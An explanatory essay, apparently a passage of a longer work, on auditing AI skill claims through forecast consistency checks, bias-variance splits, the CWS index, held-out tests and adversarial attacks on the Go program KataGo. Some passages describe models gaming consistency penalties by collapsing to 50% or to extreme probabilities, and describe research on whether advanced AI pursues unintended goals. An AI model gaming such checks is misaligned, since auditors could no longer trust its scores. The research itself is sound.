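Comparing different kinds of contradiction requires a common unit, and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses money. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning an election that exactly one of them must win. Treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if that candidate wins. A trader who sells one ticket on each candidate at 60 cents each collects $1.20 and pays out $1, for a certain profit of 20 cents.

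The trader could repeat this forever at fixed prices, so the profit would have no limit. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The trader does best here by moving both candidates from 60% to 50%. This loses 0.182 on the winner, since ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182, and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the loser. The total is a profit of 0.041 whoever wins, and this guaranteed profit is the arbitrage metric.

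For any pair of forecasts p and q on two events of which exactly one must happen, it works out as

profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

A consistent pair, such as 70% and 30%, gives zero profit. The researchers count a check as failed when the profit reaches 0.01, which is about what 50% and 60% give. The metric is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they give a profit of 0.057, more than five times as much. This makes sense because the difference between 1% and 11% matters more to anyone insuring against an event than the difference between 50% and 60%.

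### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues used this metric to test whether contradictions predict bad forecasts. They checked language models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, against ten rules, using 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. The outcomes were already known, so they could compare each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. The table gives the correlations for six of the rules and for all ten together. A correlation near 1 means the forecasters with the most violations were also the least accurate.

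| Rule | Condition | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equal probabilities for equivalent questions | 0.57 | 0.13 |
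| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional rules predicted accuracy well on both question sets. Negation, the most obvious check, correlated with accuracy in the wrong direction on the news questions. The combined score was only slightly more predictive than MMLU, a general exam on which the models' error rates had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Some of the relationship must therefore exist because better models are better at most things. A second metric, which compares each contradiction with the noise expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by sampling, gave stronger combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The researchers acknowledge that the set of forecasters was small.

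The conditional rule is also useful for this audit because averaging forecasts that obey it can produce forecasts that break it. Suppose one forecaster gives A an 80% chance and B a 90% chance if A happens, and so gives both together 72%. Another says 20%, 10% and 2%. Each obeys the rule, but their averages are 50%, 50% and 37%, and under the rule the last figure should be 25%. Averaging two forecasters who obey the negation rule always gives forecasts that obey it too. A system that pools disagreeing views could therefore pass on negation and fail on conditionals. That failure would be a clue to where its forecasts came from, though it would not make them bad.

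Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested more recent models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. They showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day's return. A program then searched all combinations of bets on the 14 answers for the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which tested every logical relation among the answers at once.

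In one case, a model assigned a probability of 40.00% to one range of returns, 38.33% to the range above it, and 81.67% to the two ranges together. The two parts add up to only 78.33%. Suppose a ticket on a range pays $1 if the return falls in it and is priced at the model's probability. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole makes 1.1 cents for certain.

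The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B was more consistent than much newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' ranking by consistency closely matched their ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would have affected their Brier scores. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in consistency but only 32 in accuracy, so an auditor with a hundred cases may learn more from contradictions than from outcomes.

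The prompt greatly affects how often a model contradicts itself. Irrelevant remarks increased GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions by as much as ten times, and even a comment that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the contradictions almost vanished. The model evidently could apply the rules of probability, but did so only when it saw the related questions together. Since most users ask one question at a time, an auditor should too, with a fresh session for each.

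Averaging five runs made GPT-OSS-120B only slightly more consistent, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five. Its contradictions were mostly stable errors, so more runs would not have cancelled them. For a model whose answers vary, averaging could hide much of the inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar point out that an averaged set of forecasts never gives the trader more profit than the separate sets do on average. Single runs are therefore worth checking as well as the published ensemble.

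### What happens when someone enforces consistency

If forecasts that contradict each other tend to be less accurate, removing the contradictions might improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program wrote a related question, asked the model both questions, and replaced the original forecast with the probability an arbitrage trader would have moved it to. It repeated the correction up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent with the rules the program enforced, but they did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent with other rules.

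This is a little surprising, because a theorem seems to guarantee an improvement. Moving a set of inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent set reduces their total squared error whatever the outcome. In the earlier example of two candidates each at 60%, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36 whoever wins, for a total of 0.52. Moving both forecasts to 50% makes each squared error 0.25, for a total of 0.50.

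But the theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total. The squared error of the winner's forecast rose from 0.16 to 0.25, and only the loser's forecast improved. The program that Paleka and colleagues wrote kept just one forecast from each group, so the theorem did not guarantee that the forecast it kept would improve. The guaranteed gain in the total is at least the sum of the squared changes, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so correcting a contradiction of a few percentage points guarantees very little.

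Instructions in the prompt produced an equally narrow improvement. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question before answering, large contradictions on negation fell from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%, but those on rephrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Training a model to forecast seems to make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares a small Qwen model before and after such training, using the checks from Paleka and colleagues. Violations on the arbitrage metric fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the rule for "and", but rose on the rule for negation. These results suggest that consistency is mostly a by-product of forecasting skill, which makes it useful evidence of skill unless it was produced by other means.

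### Consistent and wrong

A system can easily be consistent without being skilled. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question never contradicts itself on negation or paraphrase. Andrews and Sarkar describe a perfectly consistent forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150%. A developer who rewards a model for passing consistency checks may get a model that is consistent but similarly unskilled.

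Dragonevskiy found that a model can be consistent without being accurate. The experiment trained a small Qwen model to answer factual questions correctly and penalised it for any profit a trader could make from its contradictions. On negation, the typical guaranteed profit was 0.3 cents per dollar, against 33 cents for a model trained on the facts alone. But two of the four training runs produced models that did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Some of the failed models put every probability at 50%. Others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

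In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a penalty based on the Brier score for claims with known answers. Eight of ten runs then met the preset standard for stability, and the trained models were about as accurate as the controls (84.8% of facts right, against 83.2%). The models also became more consistent on a rule not covered in training, about chains such as "A is higher than B and B is higher than C". Consistency training can therefore produce something more general than a memorised check, but apparently only if the model is also trained to be right. With a larger model, one run in four still collapsed.

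Defenders of consistency checks can accept all this, because they treat consistency as necessary for skill, and none of the researchers here propose it as a replacement for accuracy where accuracy is measurable. Paleka and colleagues also expect that a model without a consistent picture of the world will struggle to pass many different checks, and they suggest having an opponent search for checks the model is likely to fail. Dragonevskiy built a simple opponent of this kind. It bet on a mix of genuine contradictions and decoys without knowing which were which, and it learned to put 75% of its money on the genuine ones, up from about half.

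These replies are fairly convincing, but they change what an auditor should do. Passing a published check is weak evidence if the developer could have trained on it, so the auditor needs new checks. It also helps to look at the model's confidence. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B contradicted itself very little on most of the standard rules, but Dragonevskiy found that it gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0% or 100%. A model that is certain about everything can easily satisfy rules such as the one for "and", whether or not it is right. Confidence that varies with what a model could plausibly know is harder to fake. SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, was more confident about real things than about invented ones.

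### When two graders disagree

Contradictions between systems can also put an upper limit on their average accuracy. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the observation that two experts who disagree on a question cannot both be right. If two systems disagree on 30% of a test, at least one is wrong on each of those questions, so their average accuracy is at most 85%.

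The method can work without a record of who gave which answer to each question. Suppose graders A and B each mark the same 20 essays as pass or fail. A passes 16 and fails 4, while B passes 6 and fails 14. If more than 12 essays deserve to pass, B has passed fewer than half of them. If 12 or fewer deserve to pass, then at least 8 deserve to fail, and A has failed at most half of those. So whatever the right marks are, at least one grader is right about no more than half of the good essays or no more than half of the bad ones. Corrada-Emmanuel automates this reasoning with a program that takes a minimum accuracy set by the user and raises an alarm if no possible answer key would let all the graders reach it.

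The alarm is useful when one AI system grades another, a common arrangement that leaves open how to check the grader. It works without knowledge of the subject, but it does not show which grader is wrong. It also never goes off when the graders agree, so it would have missed the unanimous mistakes in *Unanimously Wrong*.

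## The case for splitting error into bias and variance

An auditor can also ask a system the same question many times and split its error into bias and variance. Averaging the answers reduces the variance but not the bias. Proponents of this approach would measure both before deciding how much weight to give a high score.

Suppose human experts have an average Brier score of 0.12 on a set of forecasts, and a system's single runs score 0.15, of which 0.10 is squared bias and 0.05 is variance. Averaging three independent runs lowers the score to 0.117, slightly better than the experts, so the superhuman result depends entirely on averaging. If the squared bias were 0.13, the system could not beat the experts however many runs were averaged. If single runs scored 0.11, it would beat them without averaging.

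### Thirty runs per question

Hägele and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, asked how advanced AI systems will fail. A system might consistently pursue an unintended goal, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no particular goal. In the summer of 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

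The model answered each question 30 times on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on part of MMLU. It answered three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. The variance therefore includes the effect of changing the examples as well as the randomness of sampling.

Using only a few runs distorts the split. The average of n independent runs still contains 1/n of the variance, which the calculation counts as bias. That is half of the variance with two runs, but only about 3% with thirty. When the researchers took 100 runs from o3-mini, the estimates for the test as a whole stabilised at around 30 runs. Estimates for individual questions may need more.

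Take a question with four options, of which A is right. In 30 runs, a model picks A 18 times, B 9 times and C 3 times. Write each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The squared error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct list, (1, 0, 0, 0). A right answer has an error of 0, and a wrong answer has an error of 2 because it is off by 1 in two places. Twelve of the 30 runs are wrong, so the mean error is 0.8. The average answer is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), which gives

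bias² = 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26

variance = 0.80 − 0.26 = 0.54

error-incoherence = 0.54 / 0.80 = 0.675.

If the model had picked B in 27 runs and A in three, the mean error would be 1.8, of which 1.62 is squared bias. Its error-incoherence would be 0.1, because it would nearly always make the same mistake.

If a fraction p of the runs answers a yes-or-no question correctly, the error is 2(1 − p) and the variance is 2p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. The measure therefore distinguishes between the two earlier systems that each average 80%. System A, which always fails the same twenty tasks, has an error-incoherence of 0, while system B, which has an 80% chance of success on every task, has an error-incoherence of 0.8.

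The same formula holds for the study's software tests. In SWE-bench, a model tries to repair 500 faults in real programs, and short programs called unit tests check whether each repair works. Hägele and colleagues scored every unit test as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, again over 30 runs. The error-incoherence of a single unit test is therefore the share of runs that pass it.

For most of their multiple-choice results, they asked the models to give each option a probability and measured error on a logarithmic scale instead of squaring it. The main patterns were similar when they used squared error and when they had the models pick a single option.

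### Longer reasoning and larger models

The most robust finding is that errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held on GPQA, MMLU and SWE-bench, and on questions about a model's attitude to matters such as its own survival.

Lower accuracy on long questions doesn't explain this by itself. When accuracy falls on yes-or-no questions, error-incoherence falls too. The same happens on multiple-choice questions if the wrong answers stay spread over the options in the same proportions. So something about the long questions must have made the wrong answers more scattered.

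Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so difficulty could still explain the correlation. To control for it, the researchers split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. This is a good control, but it does not rule out an effect of how the questions are built. On some questions, a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can go wrong in several places and end at any of them. The longer runs would then scatter more whichever model answered. The experiments establish the correlation, but do not show that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent.

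Increasing the reasoning budget, the setting that controls how much a model may reason before it answers, had the opposite effect. It raised accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models notice and correct their mistakes. The drop in error-incoherence was much smaller than the difference between the shorter and longer halves. An auditor comparing two systems should therefore use the same budget for both, and should not assume that a split measured on short questions will hold for long tasks.

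The results on model size are less clear. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, and compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models had lower bias and lower variance in every group. On the easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining errors became more coherent, but on the hardest questions it fell more slowly than bias and the errors became less coherent. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families mostly followed the same pattern, except that Llama 3's errors did not become less coherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

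RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, thinks some of these upward slopes are noise. He points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell as the model got larger in four of the five groups of questions, and rose only slightly in the hardest. One of the researchers replied that two of their three ways of comparing intelligence with error-incoherence showed a clear positive relationship. However, one of those two was a survey in which eleven scientists ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence or by coherence, and the other used very small models on an artificial task. Only the third comparison used real language models, and its results were mixed, so RobertM's argument seems stronger. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship as "inconsistent".

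The artificial task is still interesting because everything about it is known. The researchers wrote a program that walks to the bottom of a four-dimensional bowl in steps of fixed length, and recorded 20,000 of its walks. They then trained small language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict each next step as a string of digits. Each model then had to walk 2,048 steps by itself from thousands of different starting points. Larger models ended closer to the bottom, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, meaning that the models learned where to go before they could get there reliably.

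The models in this experiment ran at temperature 0, so two runs from the same starting point would have been identical, and the variance came from using different starting points. It is therefore only loosely related to the variance on GPQA, where the question stays the same. RobertM adds that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is weak evidence about whether a capable system would pursue a wrong goal. This objection matters less for an audit of skill, since the auditor is looking for a lack of ability.

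### Averaging up to 32 runs

Hägele and colleagues measured the effect of an ensemble directly. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, each giving a probability for every option. They then averaged these probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers and compared ten non-overlapping groups of each size. Variance fell as 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, and bias stayed the same.

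The formula for the variance of a mean predicts this for independent runs. In the four-option example above, averaging 32 runs would leave the squared bias at 0.26 and reduce the variance from 0.54 to 0.017. The total error would fall from 0.80 to about 0.28, and error-incoherence from 0.675 to 0.06. More runs could reduce only the remaining 0.017 of variance.

This is compatible with Chen's finding that repeated runs of one model have an error correlation of 0.80. Chen measured the correlation across questions, and it is high because the runs tend to fail on the same ones, which is bias. On any one question, the runs are still separate random draws, and the spread among them is variance.

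Averaging many runs in the example gives an answer close to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), which still has an error of 0.26, while a vote among many runs would almost always pick A and have almost no error. If the model instead picked B in 27 of 30 runs, voting would raise the error from 1.8 to nearly 2. Voting can therefore remove bias or add to it, depending on whether the most common answer is right.

Another version of the split, which suits voting better, sets the bias on a question to 0 if the most common answer is right and to 1 if it is wrong. The variance is the chance that a run gives a different answer. Variance then raises the error on some questions and lowers it on others, because when the most common answer is wrong, a different answer may be right. Hägele and colleagues therefore do not compute an overall error-incoherence this way. An auditor of a system that votes can just count the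 questions on which the most common answer is wrong, since more runs will not help with those.

The researchers also note that an ensemble is often impractical for agents, because many actions are irreversible.

### The rock and the nearly perfect model

Error-incoherence describes a system's errors and does not by itself explain its successes. Suppose one model has memorised the answers to 90% of a test's four-option questions, and another has learned rules that answer the same 90%. Both guess at random on the rest. All of their error comes from these guesses, so both have an error-incoherence of 0.5, and the split cannot show which one has learned how the domain works.

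The score also depends on settings unrelated to skill. At temperature 0 and with a fixed prompt, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so nearly all of its error counts as bias. The model that Abreu and colleagues trained on a hundred unreliable experts would then look coherent, although its accuracy came from averaging those experts during training. Low variance is therefore not evidence against aggregated noise unless the auditor has reason to think the averaging could only have happened after training.

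RobertM objects that a nearly perfect model can have an extreme score. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 makes hardly any errors, but its error-incoherence is about 0.999. The same problem arises with less extreme numbers. A model that answers each four-option question correctly in 99% of its runs has an error-incoherence of at least 0.99, while a model that guesses at random scores 0.5 and so counts as more coherent on this measure.

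One of the researchers replied that the ratio is meant to describe what the errors look like, not how many there are. A powerful model's rare failures are less dangerous if they don't all push towards the same wrong goal. This is a fair answer to the study's question about safety. But someone judging a superhuman score also needs to know how large the error is, so alongside accuracy, an audit should report squared bias and variance separately instead of only their ratio.

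The opposite complaint is that a broken model that always gives the same answer is "extremely coherent", and so is a rock. The researcher accepted this for the broken model, but replied that the measure is undefined for the rock until someone specifies a target and a way to compare the rock's behaviour with it. That is technically right, but the broken model is enough to show that low error-incoherence does not require any skill.

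Part of the dispute was about the word "incoherent". Most readers take it to mean muddled reasoning, which the experiments did not measure. In another reply, the research team agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" for what they had studied. They also conceded that some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligent systems. Hägele and colleagues used "incoherence" in the abstract they presented at the ICLR conference, and have since changed it to "error-incoherence".

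Some tasks have no single right answer to measure error against. Good poker players deliberately vary how they play the same hand, because an opponent could exploit a fixed habit. A measure that treats one of those plays as correct would count good play as variance. The researchers accept that their method needs well-defined targets, such as an answer key or unit tests.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, sees this as a serious limit for organisations that check a system once and then rely on it. A system's answers might stay consistent with each other while gradually moving away from the truth, for instance after a series of updates. Kinne calls this "epistemic drift", and has an interest in the subject as the founder of VeracIQ, a patent-pending method for detecting it. The criticism is partly unfair, because bias is measured against the truth, so a drifting system would show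 more of it on any test with current answers. Without those answers, though, an auditor can measure only variance, which a steady drift would not affect.

### An index that a rock cannot pass

The rock scores well because it answers every case in the same way. An expert is consistent too, but gives different answers to cases that differ. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, measures both properties at once. The psychologists Weiss and Shanteau proposed it in 2003 for judging professionals whose work has no answer key, such as teachers who grade essays or magistrates who pass sentence. It is the ratio

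CWS = variation between different cases / variation between repeats of the same case.

For numerical answers, the two kinds of variation are the "mean squares" that statisticians use in an analysis of variance. With k cases and n repeats of each,

between cases = n × Σ(case average − overall average)² / (k − 1)

between repeats = Σ(answer − case average)² / (k(n − 1)).

In the table, four imaginary judges each rate the same four patients' risk of heart failure twice, on a scale from 0 to 100. The patients run from healthiest to sickest.

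| Judge | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Between cases | Between repeats | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 15, 25 | 45, 35 | 55, 65 | 85, 75 | 1,333 | 50 | 26.7 |
| Erratic | 20, 60 | 70, 30 | 40, 80 | 50, 90 | 333 | 800 | 0.4 |
| Rock | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Backwards | 85, 75 | 55, 65 | 45, 35 | 15, 25 | 1,333 | 50 | 26.7 |

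The steady judge's averages for the four patients are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the overall average is 50. The squared distances from 50 are 900, 100, 100 and 900, which add up to 2,000, so the variation between cases is 2 × 2,000 / 3, or 1,333. Each of the eight ratings is 5 points from its patient's average, so the variation between repeats is 8 × 25 / 4, or 50. Dividing 1,333 by 50 gives 26.7.

The rock now fails because it does not distinguish between the patients. Adding a little random noise to its answers would give it a score, but with many cases that score would be close to 1, the usual result for answers unrelated to the case. The index cannot detect when ratings are backwards. The backwards judge rates the healthiest patients highest and still gets exactly the same score as the steady judge.

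Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested the index on two tasks where they could also measure accuracy. In one, twenty students saw addition and multiplication problems for a few seconds and then estimated the answers in their heads. They did 64 problems at each of six levels, and did every problem twice. The researchers ranked the students by CWS and by the average size of their errors, and the two rankings correlated at 0.46.

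In the other task, twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from nine points between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away. The researchers computed CWS only from how far the ball rolled, without using the position of the target or the direction of the shot. Even so, the ranking by CWS correlated at 0.68 with the ranking by accuracy.

These correlations are moderate and come from small groups, but they are impressive for an index that ignores the right answers. The index was worse at showing how hard a task was. One of the best students scored 3.2 on multiplying two-digit numbers and 15.6 on multiplying three-digit numbers, although the second task is much harder. This may be partly because products of three-digit numbers cover a much wider range, which makes the cases easier to tell apart.

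A rival measure, which ranked people by how close their answers were to the group's average, did better in both experiments. Weiss and colleagues found that its correlation with accuracy was 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for putting. This supports averaging, but the method depends on people's errors mostly cancelling out. It would be riskier for a panel of language models, which often make the same mistakes.

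The researchers also checked whether each student's answers followed the pattern of true addition or multiplication, which is similar to the consistency checks other auditors recommend. The result of this check had a correlation of only 0.05 with accuracy. Nearly all the students followed the right pattern, so the check did little to distinguish accurate students from inaccurate ones.

Weiss and colleagues warn that a high CWS is "necessary but not sufficient" for skill, because someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can also score well. For example, a system that classified X-rays by which hospital's scanner made them could be very consistent and separate the images clearly without responding to any sign of disease. The index also works only for tasks that produce numbers and that a person can meaningfully repeat.

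### Applying the idea to AI systems

Nobody seems to have published a CWS value for an AI system. The closest relative in AI research is the intraclass correlation, which Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied to AI agents. It is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks:

intraclass correlation = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks).

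It equals (CWS − 1) / (CWS + n − 1), where CWS is the older index and n is the number of repeats. The steady judge's CWS of 26.7 gives a value of 0.93.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran two OpenAI models with web search on GAIA, a test whose questions require reasoning and tool use, with 64 runs per question. On the hardest level, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time and had an intraclass correlation of 0.30, so about 70% of the variation in its results came from differences between runs on the same question. GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.63. They conclude that the improvement was a real gain in capability rather than lucky sampling.

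That conclusion is probably right, but mainly because a gain of 38 points over 64 runs per question is far too large to be luck. GPT-5's correlation also fell as the questions became harder, from 0.77 on the easiest level to 0.63 on the hardest, which fits the finding that longer tasks produce more scattered errors. But the hardest level has only 26 questions, and the researchers counted runs over two minutes as wrong, so some of the inconsistency may come from slow tools.

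More basically, they computed the correlation on whether each answer was right, whereas CWS uses the answers themselves. The predictable System A therefore scores 1, and the erratic System B scores 0. An agent that got everything right would have no variation and so no score, like the rock. A low value can mean that the agent is erratic or that the tasks are equally hard for it. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in comparing different configurations of an agent on the same task. On a set of astronomy questions, almost all the runs used the same weak specialist model, so the configurations barely differed and telling them apart took far more runs.

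An auditor who wants something closer to CWS should compute it on the answers, such as probabilities, prices or risk ratings. The index suits AI systems better than people in one respect, because a fresh session has no memory of the previous answer. But at temperature 0, answers to exact repeats would barely vary, so the index would be enormous for any system that responds to its input. It seems better to vary details that should not matter, such as the wording of a case or the order of the symptoms. The index would then show whether real differences between patients affect the answer more than those details do.

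How to divide a limited number of runs depends on what the auditor wants to measure. Mustahsan and colleagues show that testing more tasks with fewer runs each gives a better estimate of average accuracy. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, spreading 400 runs evenly over 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than spreading them over ten. Separating the two kinds of variance takes more runs per task. The paper's estimates of the intraclass correlation settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on more structured tasks, and after at least 32 on complex reasoning.

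## The case for testing outside the claimed domain

Running a system thirty times on the same questions shows how steady its answers are, but only on those questions. Other auditors prefer to test it on cases that share the domain's structure but look different on the surface. They expect a system that has learned the structure to keep its advantage on these cases, and a system that only averages familiar answers to lose it, because it has no familiar answers to average.

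Suppose a hundred doctors have written about a common rash, and more of them name the right cause than any wrong one. A model that returns the most common answer will name the right cause. But if a patient also has a rare blood disorder, and none of the hundred has written about the combination, the model has to work out how one condition affects the other. The small model trained on fictional experts did poorly at this kind of task.

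The useful new cases lie outside the test that produced the score, but within what a user would take the claim to cover. For example, a claim to diagnose kidney disease covers patients at a hospital that the developers have never dealt with. Nobody would fault a chess engine for being unable to play Go, because a claim about chess doesn't cover Go.

### Building a held-out test

An auditor can hold out cases in several ways:

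- by time, using cases that appeared after the system's training ended
- by source, such as patients from a hospital that supplied no training data
- by subfield, such as training a diagnostic model on everything except kidney disease and then testing it on kidney disease
- by changing a rule, so that the right answer changes too
- by changing an irrelevant detail, so that the right answer stays the same.

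Holding out cases by time is the simplest method. Hiding recent cases from the developers, as Microsoft's team did with MAI-DxO, is not enough if the underlying language model may have been trained on them, so the auditor also needs to know when that model's training data end. Holding out cases by source catches shortcuts, such as the X-ray system recognising a hospital's scanner. Holding out a subfield works only for someone who controls the training, because nobody can remove kidney disease from a language model already trained on much of the web.

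Testers can change a rule or an irrelevant detail in a question with any model, and the two changes are best used together. For example, if a question gives a dosing rule of 2 mg per kilogram and a patient who weighs 60 kg, the answer is 120 mg. Changing the patient's name should not affect the answer, but changing the rule to 3 mg per kilogram should raise it to 180 mg. A system that has memorised "120" will still be right after the name change but wrong after the rule change. Unlike a consistency check, this test has an answer key, so it also catches answers that are consistently wrong.

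Rewriting a question can make it harder for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. The models that Hu and colleagues tested, for example, seem to have misread the rotated chess boards. An auditor could check for this by asking the model to list the pieces before it rates the position. Removing multiple-choice options, as Chen did, makes questions harder for people too, since they can no longer rule some options out or notice that their own answer is missing. Auditors therefore need to compare a fall in the model's score with the change in people's scores on the same questions.

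The held-out cases must also stay hidden while the developers decide which version to publish. Suppose they build 20 versions that are all truly 80% accurate, with independent errors, and test each on the same 100 cases. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best of the 20 scores is on average nearly 1.9 standard errors too high. The developers would report about 87% for a system that is right 80% of the time. The chosen version would score about 80% on a second set of cases that played no part in the choice.

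### How large a drop matters

New cases may simply be harder than the old ones. The way to find out is to give the same new cases to human experts and subtract their drop from the system's:

excess drop = (system's old score − system's new score) − (experts' old score − experts' new score).

In the table, three imaginary systems start with the same ten-point lead over the experts.

| | Original cases | New cases | Drop | Excess drop |
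|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 74% | 6 points | |
| System X | 90% | 84% | 6 points | 0 points |
| System Y | 90% | 78% | 12 points | 6 points |
| System Z | 90% | 62% | 28 points | 22 points |

System X and the experts have both lost six points, so its lead is unchanged. System Y's lead has shrunk from ten points to four. System Z now does worse than the experts, and its original score was a poor predictor of its performance on these cases.

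Small tests can't measure an excess drop well, because it combines the sampling error of four scores. If each score comes from 200 independent answers, the standard error of System Y's excess drop is

√((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 200) = 0.055,

or 5.5 points, nearly as much as the excess drop itself. With 2,000 answers per score it would be about 1.8 points. Rewriting old cases usually helps, because both versions of a case share most of its difficulty. Each expert should then see only one version, since people remember a case and a fresh session of a language model does not.

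Measuring the drop in percentage points can also understate a large change when a system starts near 100% accuracy. If a system falls from 99% to 95% while the experts fall from 70% to 66%, the excess drop is zero, but the system makes five times as many errors as before and the experts make only about 13% more. An auditor who cares about rare failures should report the change in error rates as well.

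### Opponents that beat KataGo but lose to amateurs

The best-known failure of this kind comes from Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program published in 2019, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores the suggested moves.

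Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs called adversaries specifically to beat KataGo. Each adversary played repeatedly against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position, which let it predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

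The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo, which was playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This was a real error, since KataGo had trained under those rules, but it had more to do with scoring than with fighting over territory. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing whenever a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

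They trained a second adversary against this repaired version, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It found a much more serious weakness, which also worked against the original KataGo:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

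The adversary wins by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounding the ring from outside and capturing it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

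Most amateurs beat the adversary at Go, although it beats a program that beats professionals. This rules out the simplest explanation of its wins, that Wang and colleagues had trained a stronger player.

Other superhuman programs shared the weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low but remarkable for a player this weak, especially one that kept predicting its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo.

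One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. The weakness is therefore a general pattern that a person can learn to exploit, rather than one memorised sequence of moves.

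### Three attempts to fix it

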